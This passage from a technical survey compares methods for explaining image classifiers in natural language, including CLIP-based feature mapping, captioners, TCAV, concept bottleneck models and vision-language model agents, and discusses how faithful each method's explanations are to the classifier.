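Zhao and colleagues also trained a shape classifier on pictures in which colour was a misleading cue, with 90% of the cubes coloured blue, for example. They identified the 175 of 2,048 features that were most useful for recognising colour and set them to zero. Accuracy on pictures with balanced colours rose from 75.7% to 84.3%, which confirms that the classifier had relied on colour. TextCAM's top words shifted from colours to shapes, while the heatmaps stayed much the same. Part of this shift is automatic, because features set to zero drop out of the sum. Still, the shift suggests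 that TextCAM had correctly associated those features with colour.

### What changes when CLIP replaces captions

Nobody has to write captions, and the vocabulary can include backgrounds, which the CUB sentences leave out. One example is FaithTrace's "wetland habitat" for the misclassified jay.

If FLEX labels a feature map "red", a researcher can look up the captions behind the label to check where the word came from, and count how many of the same birds also had a crest. Outsiders can't make this check with CLIP because OpenAI, which developed it, has not released the image-text pairs on which it trained the model.

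Features that occur together also cause a less visible problem. The map to CLIP learns to predict CLIP's numbers for a photograph from the classifier's features. Suppose most long-necked birds in the photographs stand in water, and the classifier detects only the neck. CLIP's numbers will reflect both the neck and the water, so the map with the smallest average error will turn the classifier's response to a long neck into a mixture of "long neck" and "wetland". An explanation could then mention a wetland that the classifier never detected.

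Researchers can test for this without the training captions. They could paste the heron onto a plain background and check whether the mapped features still match "wetland habitat". If they do, the phrase probably came from the map.

CLIP is the better choice for everyday photographs, where its wide vocabulary outweighs the loss of transparency. If CLIP handles a specialised collection poorly, a few thousand carefully written captions may be worth collecting instead.

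### Alternatives to explaining the features

Several other approaches also produce words about images, and readers can easily mistake their output for an explanation of the classifier. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a 2017 method by Kim and colleagues, represents a concept with example images. A *concept bottleneck model* must predict a list of named concepts before it predicts the class. The other approaches in the table are captioners, generators trained on human explanations, classifiers built from CLIP, and general vision-language models.

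| Approach | Explains the given classifier? | Classifier has to change? | Annotation needed | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner with attention | No, describes the image | No | Captions | Free sentences |
| NLX-GPT, Uni-NLX | No, justify an answer | No | Human explanations | Free sentences |
| TCAV | Yes, for a whole class | No | Example images of each concept | Anything that pictures can show |
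| Concept bottleneck model | No, explains itself | Yes | Concept labels, or CLIP in their place | Fixed list |
| CLIP-style classifier | No, replaces it | Yes | None | Any phrase |
| Vision-language model | Only if it can test the classifier | No | None | Free sentences |

### Captioners: better for many images than for one

A captioner with attention can produce a heatmap for each word it writes. The heatmap shows which parts of the image the captioner weighted. It does not explain the convolutional network being studied, because the captioner is a different network.

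Grad-CAM can produce heatmaps even for captioners without attention, because the score $y^c$ can be for a word in a caption instead of a class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that common captioners, which combine a convolutional network with an LSTM, often locate the right regions without training on labelled regions. These heatmaps explain why the captioner chose a word, but not why a separate classifier chose a species.

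Captioners can still help to find a classifier's faults when applied to many images. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) describes an earlier method, Bias-to-Text, which captions misclassified images and extracts keywords from the captions. If "water" occurred in 60% of the captions for birds wrongly labelled as grebes but in only 10% of the other captions, this would suggest that the classifier treats water as evidence of a grebe. Replacing the background and running the classifier again could test this. The captioner doesn't need any information about the classifier, because the images are already sorted by whether the classifier labelled them correctly.

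### Generators trained on human explanations

NLX-GPT generates an answer and its explanation as one text sequence, whereas earlier systems used one network to answer and another to explain. Uni-NLX extends this design to seven tasks. Using one model should make the explanation more consistent with the answer, but the model still learns what to write from human explanations.

Sammani and Deligiannis, who helped develop both models, later warned that such generators are prone to a "shortcut bias", which can make an explanation meaningless even when it scores highly against human text. Still, these models write fluently and are much faster than the zero-shot method because they need only one pass per explanation. They suit applications where readers want a readable justification and don't need an account of the computation.

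*CAuSE* is designed to keep the text fluent while tying it to a particular classifier. It passes the classifier's internal numbers to GPT-2 in place of the first word, and a copy of the classifier's last layers must recover the prediction from GPT-2's output.

The training also includes *interchange interventions*. The program runs two inputs through the classifier, inserts some activations from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. It does the same in the copy and penalises any difference between the results. This is meant to make the copy reproduce both the classifier's final answers and the effects of changes inside it.

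In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on in a photograph. A version of the method trained only on human explanations wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", while the full method wrote "yes because it is black and white". The second explanation is less convincing as a justification but more useful, because it suggests that the classifier may have relied on the lack of colour. The paper doesn't report whether a colour version of the photograph changed the answer, so this is unconfirmed.

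The guarantee is also incomplete, because the copied layers receive GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the sentence, rather than the sentence that people read. These tens of thousands of numbers can easily carry information that doesn't appear in the chosen words. The copy could therefore match the classifier closely even if the sentence leaves out the reason for the classifier's decision.

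### TCAV for a suspected cue

TCAV starts from a cue that the user suspects the network relies on, such as stripes for "zebra". It measures the share of zebra photographs for which a small step in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra score. If the score would rise for 80 of 100 photographs, the result is 0.8. Repeating the test with random sets of pictures shows whether the result is unusual.

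The result is always 0 or 1 when it is computed on the feature vector of a classifier with a linear final layer, because the gradient is the same for every photograph. Results from earlier layers can show that a concept matters for some zebras and not for others.

TCAV doesn't generate words and can test only concepts that the user has already thought of, but those concepts don't need names that CLIP can represent. A hospital that suspects its classifier relies on a faint artefact from one scanner could collect images with that artefact and use them to test its suspicion directly.

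### Concept bottlenecks: explanations built into the model

In a simple concept bottleneck model, the class score is a weighted sum of concept scores:

$$y^c=\sum_j v^c_j\,q_j(x)$$

Here $q_j(x)$ is the model's score for concept $j$ in image $x$, and $v^c_j$ is the weight of that concept for class $c$. Suppose a photograph scores 0.9 for "red crest", 0.8 for "thick beak" and 0.1 for "water", and the weights for "cardinal" are 3, 1 and −2. The contributions are 2.7, 0.8 and −0.2, and the class score is 3.3. The explanation is exact at this stage because only the concept scores can affect the result. A user who notices that the crest is really a red leaf can set that score to zero, which lowers the class score to 0.6.

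The exactness doesn't extend to the concept scores, because a network still computes the score for "red crest" from the pixels and may respond to something that usually appears with a crest. One version of CCNN had this problem with its filter for "red leg".

Concept labels can take a lot of work to produce. Labelling every CUB image with all 312 attributes takes about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. As Yamauchi and colleagues note in the TEXTER paper, Label-Free CBM avoids this work by using CLIP to label the concepts, and Hybrid CBM adds concepts written by a language model. Using CLIP removes the labelling work but brings back the uncertainty about what CLIP has learned.

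Changing the network may also reduce its accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues report that class activation mapping, a heatmap method, required rearranging the last layers of VGG-16 and retraining it, which raised the error rate from 30.4% to 33.4%. Concept bottlenecks make a different change, so the loss may be larger or smaller, but the same trade-off applies.

The larger problem is that a bottleneck model's concepts don't explain the predictions of an existing classifier. Even if both models label a bird "cardinal", the existing classifier may have relied on the branch in the image. Concept bottlenecks therefore make most sense for new systems in fields with an agreed list of criteria, such as the signs a doctor checks before making a diagnosis.

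### Classifiers built from CLIP

CLIP can classify images without further training. A program compares a photograph with phrases such as "a photo of a cardinal" and picks the class with the highest similarity. It can also compare the photograph with descriptions such as "a red crest" and average the similarities for each species, which makes the descriptions part of the calculation. Sammani and Deligiannis point out that such methods need a model with a shared space for images and text, so they can't explain an ordinary classifier.

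Even here, a phrase may not match what the model responds to. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by the classroom behind them and scientists partly by a traditional laboratory. The similarity to "a picture of a scientist" is an exact part of the calculation, but the score doesn't show that much of it comes from the laboratory. Likewise, a high similarity to "a red crest" could come from other features of red-crested birds.

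CLIP is a good choice when a developer has no training images or needs to change the list of classes often. It doesn't help explain why an existing bird classifier failed.

### Vision-language models without access to the classifier

The easiest approach in 2026 is to give a vision-language model the photograph and the predicted class, and ask it to explain the prediction. The explanation will usually be sensible, but neither input contains any information about the classifier's features.

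*CAuSE* includes one of the few measurements of how closely vision-language models match another network's predictions. The researchers prompted two, LLaVA and PaLiGemma, to explain the decisions of classifiers that take both images and text. They then compared the label in each model's output with the classifier's prediction, using an F1 score where 100 means perfect agreement.

The prompted models did roughly as well as guessing. They scored between 46 and 58 on hateful memes, which have two possible labels, and between 31 and 39 on the task of judging whether a photograph supports a statement, which has three. Adding two examples of the classifier's decisions to the prompt didn't reliably help, and it lowered LLaVA's score on the memes from 58 to 47.

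Fine-tuning the two models on the classifier's decisions raised their scores to about 72 and 65. But GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, scored between 93 and 99 on the three-label task when given the classifier's internal numbers, even without the copied layers and interchange interventions. Access to those numbers evidently mattered more than general knowledge about images.

LLaVA did much better on everyday questions about photographs, with scores of 88 and 91, higher than any of the full *CAuSE* method's scores on the same dataset. This is probably because LLaVA and the classifier often both got the right answer. Such agreement is weak evidence that LLaVA followed the classifier, and it would disappear when the classifier makes an unusual mistake.

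These measurements also compare only labels, so a model could match every label and still give the wrong reason each time. LLaVA and PaLiGemma are weak by current standards. Newer models would describe the images far better, but their explanations would still be guesses about which visible feature the classifier used.

Adding a heatmap helps a vision-language model narrow down which features a classifier used, but doesn't identify them. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the model would receive the same picture and nearly the same heatmap for both classifiers, so it would have only the predicted label, "cube" or "blue", to indicate whether to describe shape or colour. A label such as "cardinal" would not indicate which of the two mattered.

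Vision-language models may be more useful for explaining how to read a heatmap. For *Conversational Explanations* (2025), researchers prompted one to generate conversations with non-experts about Grad-CAM and three other methods. They told it, for example, that red pixels in a SHAP explanation raise the probability of a class and blue pixels lower it. With this information, a model can correct a reader who thinks red means danger, without having to guess why the classifier made its prediction.

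### Vision-language models that run experiments

A vision-language model can reveal more about a classifier if it receives the classifier's results. In *DEXTER*, a program searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that the classifier scores highly for one class. A vision-language model then writes a report from captions of these pictures. The method needs no training images or captions of the classifier's data.

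In a user study, 100 participants compared DEXTER's pictures with heatmaps of the features that the classifier used. They preferred DEXTER to an earlier method for meaning and context, but preferred the earlier method for shape, texture and colour. This is a drawback for explaining bird classifiers, because bird species often differ in those properties. The image generator may also add details of its own. If it nearly always adds snow around huskies, DEXTER's report may mention snow whether or not the classifier responds to it.

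Li and colleagues' system, SAIA, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to design experiments, in which it proposes a cue, generates or edits images, and records the classifier's scores. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the cue. If the scores don't differ enough, it revises the conclusion and starts again. In one case, it first concluded that a system it was testing recognised teddy bears by "educational settings", but the new images suggested that the system relied on a child playing with the bear.

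The researchers tested SAIA on 130 systems they built with known cues. Each system combines an object detector with a second model that checks for a cue, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowers the score if the cue is missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores of new images better than descriptions from an agent that didn't check its conclusions, and better than those from the best of ten such agents. When GPT-4 compared descriptions with the true cue, it chose SAIA's about 60% of the time for strong cues, where 50% would mean no difference.

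Some of the systems depended on two cues. When both had to be present, SAIA found both in four of five cases. When either was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after the first success.

The most direct evidence on general knowledge comes from systems with unexpected cues, such as one that recognises aprons only on men. SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for these than for systems that matched common associations. Li and colleagues think this is likely because the language model's priors limit the hypotheses it generates. Accuracy still improved with each round of testing, so evidence from the classifier partly offset those priors. The test may overstate how well the method works, because most of the cues were short phrases that the second model could recognise, whereas a real fault might have no obvious name.

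SAIA describes what a classifier tends to rely on for a class, not why it gave one photograph its label. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, propose a check better suited to single images. They asked vision-language models to explain their own answers, extracted the visual concepts from each explanation, and edited the images to change those concepts. In 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and the effects of the edits. The same procedure would work for a bird classifier. If a sentence attributes the label "cardinal" to a red crest, an image editor can remove only the crest, and the classifier can then score the edited photograph.
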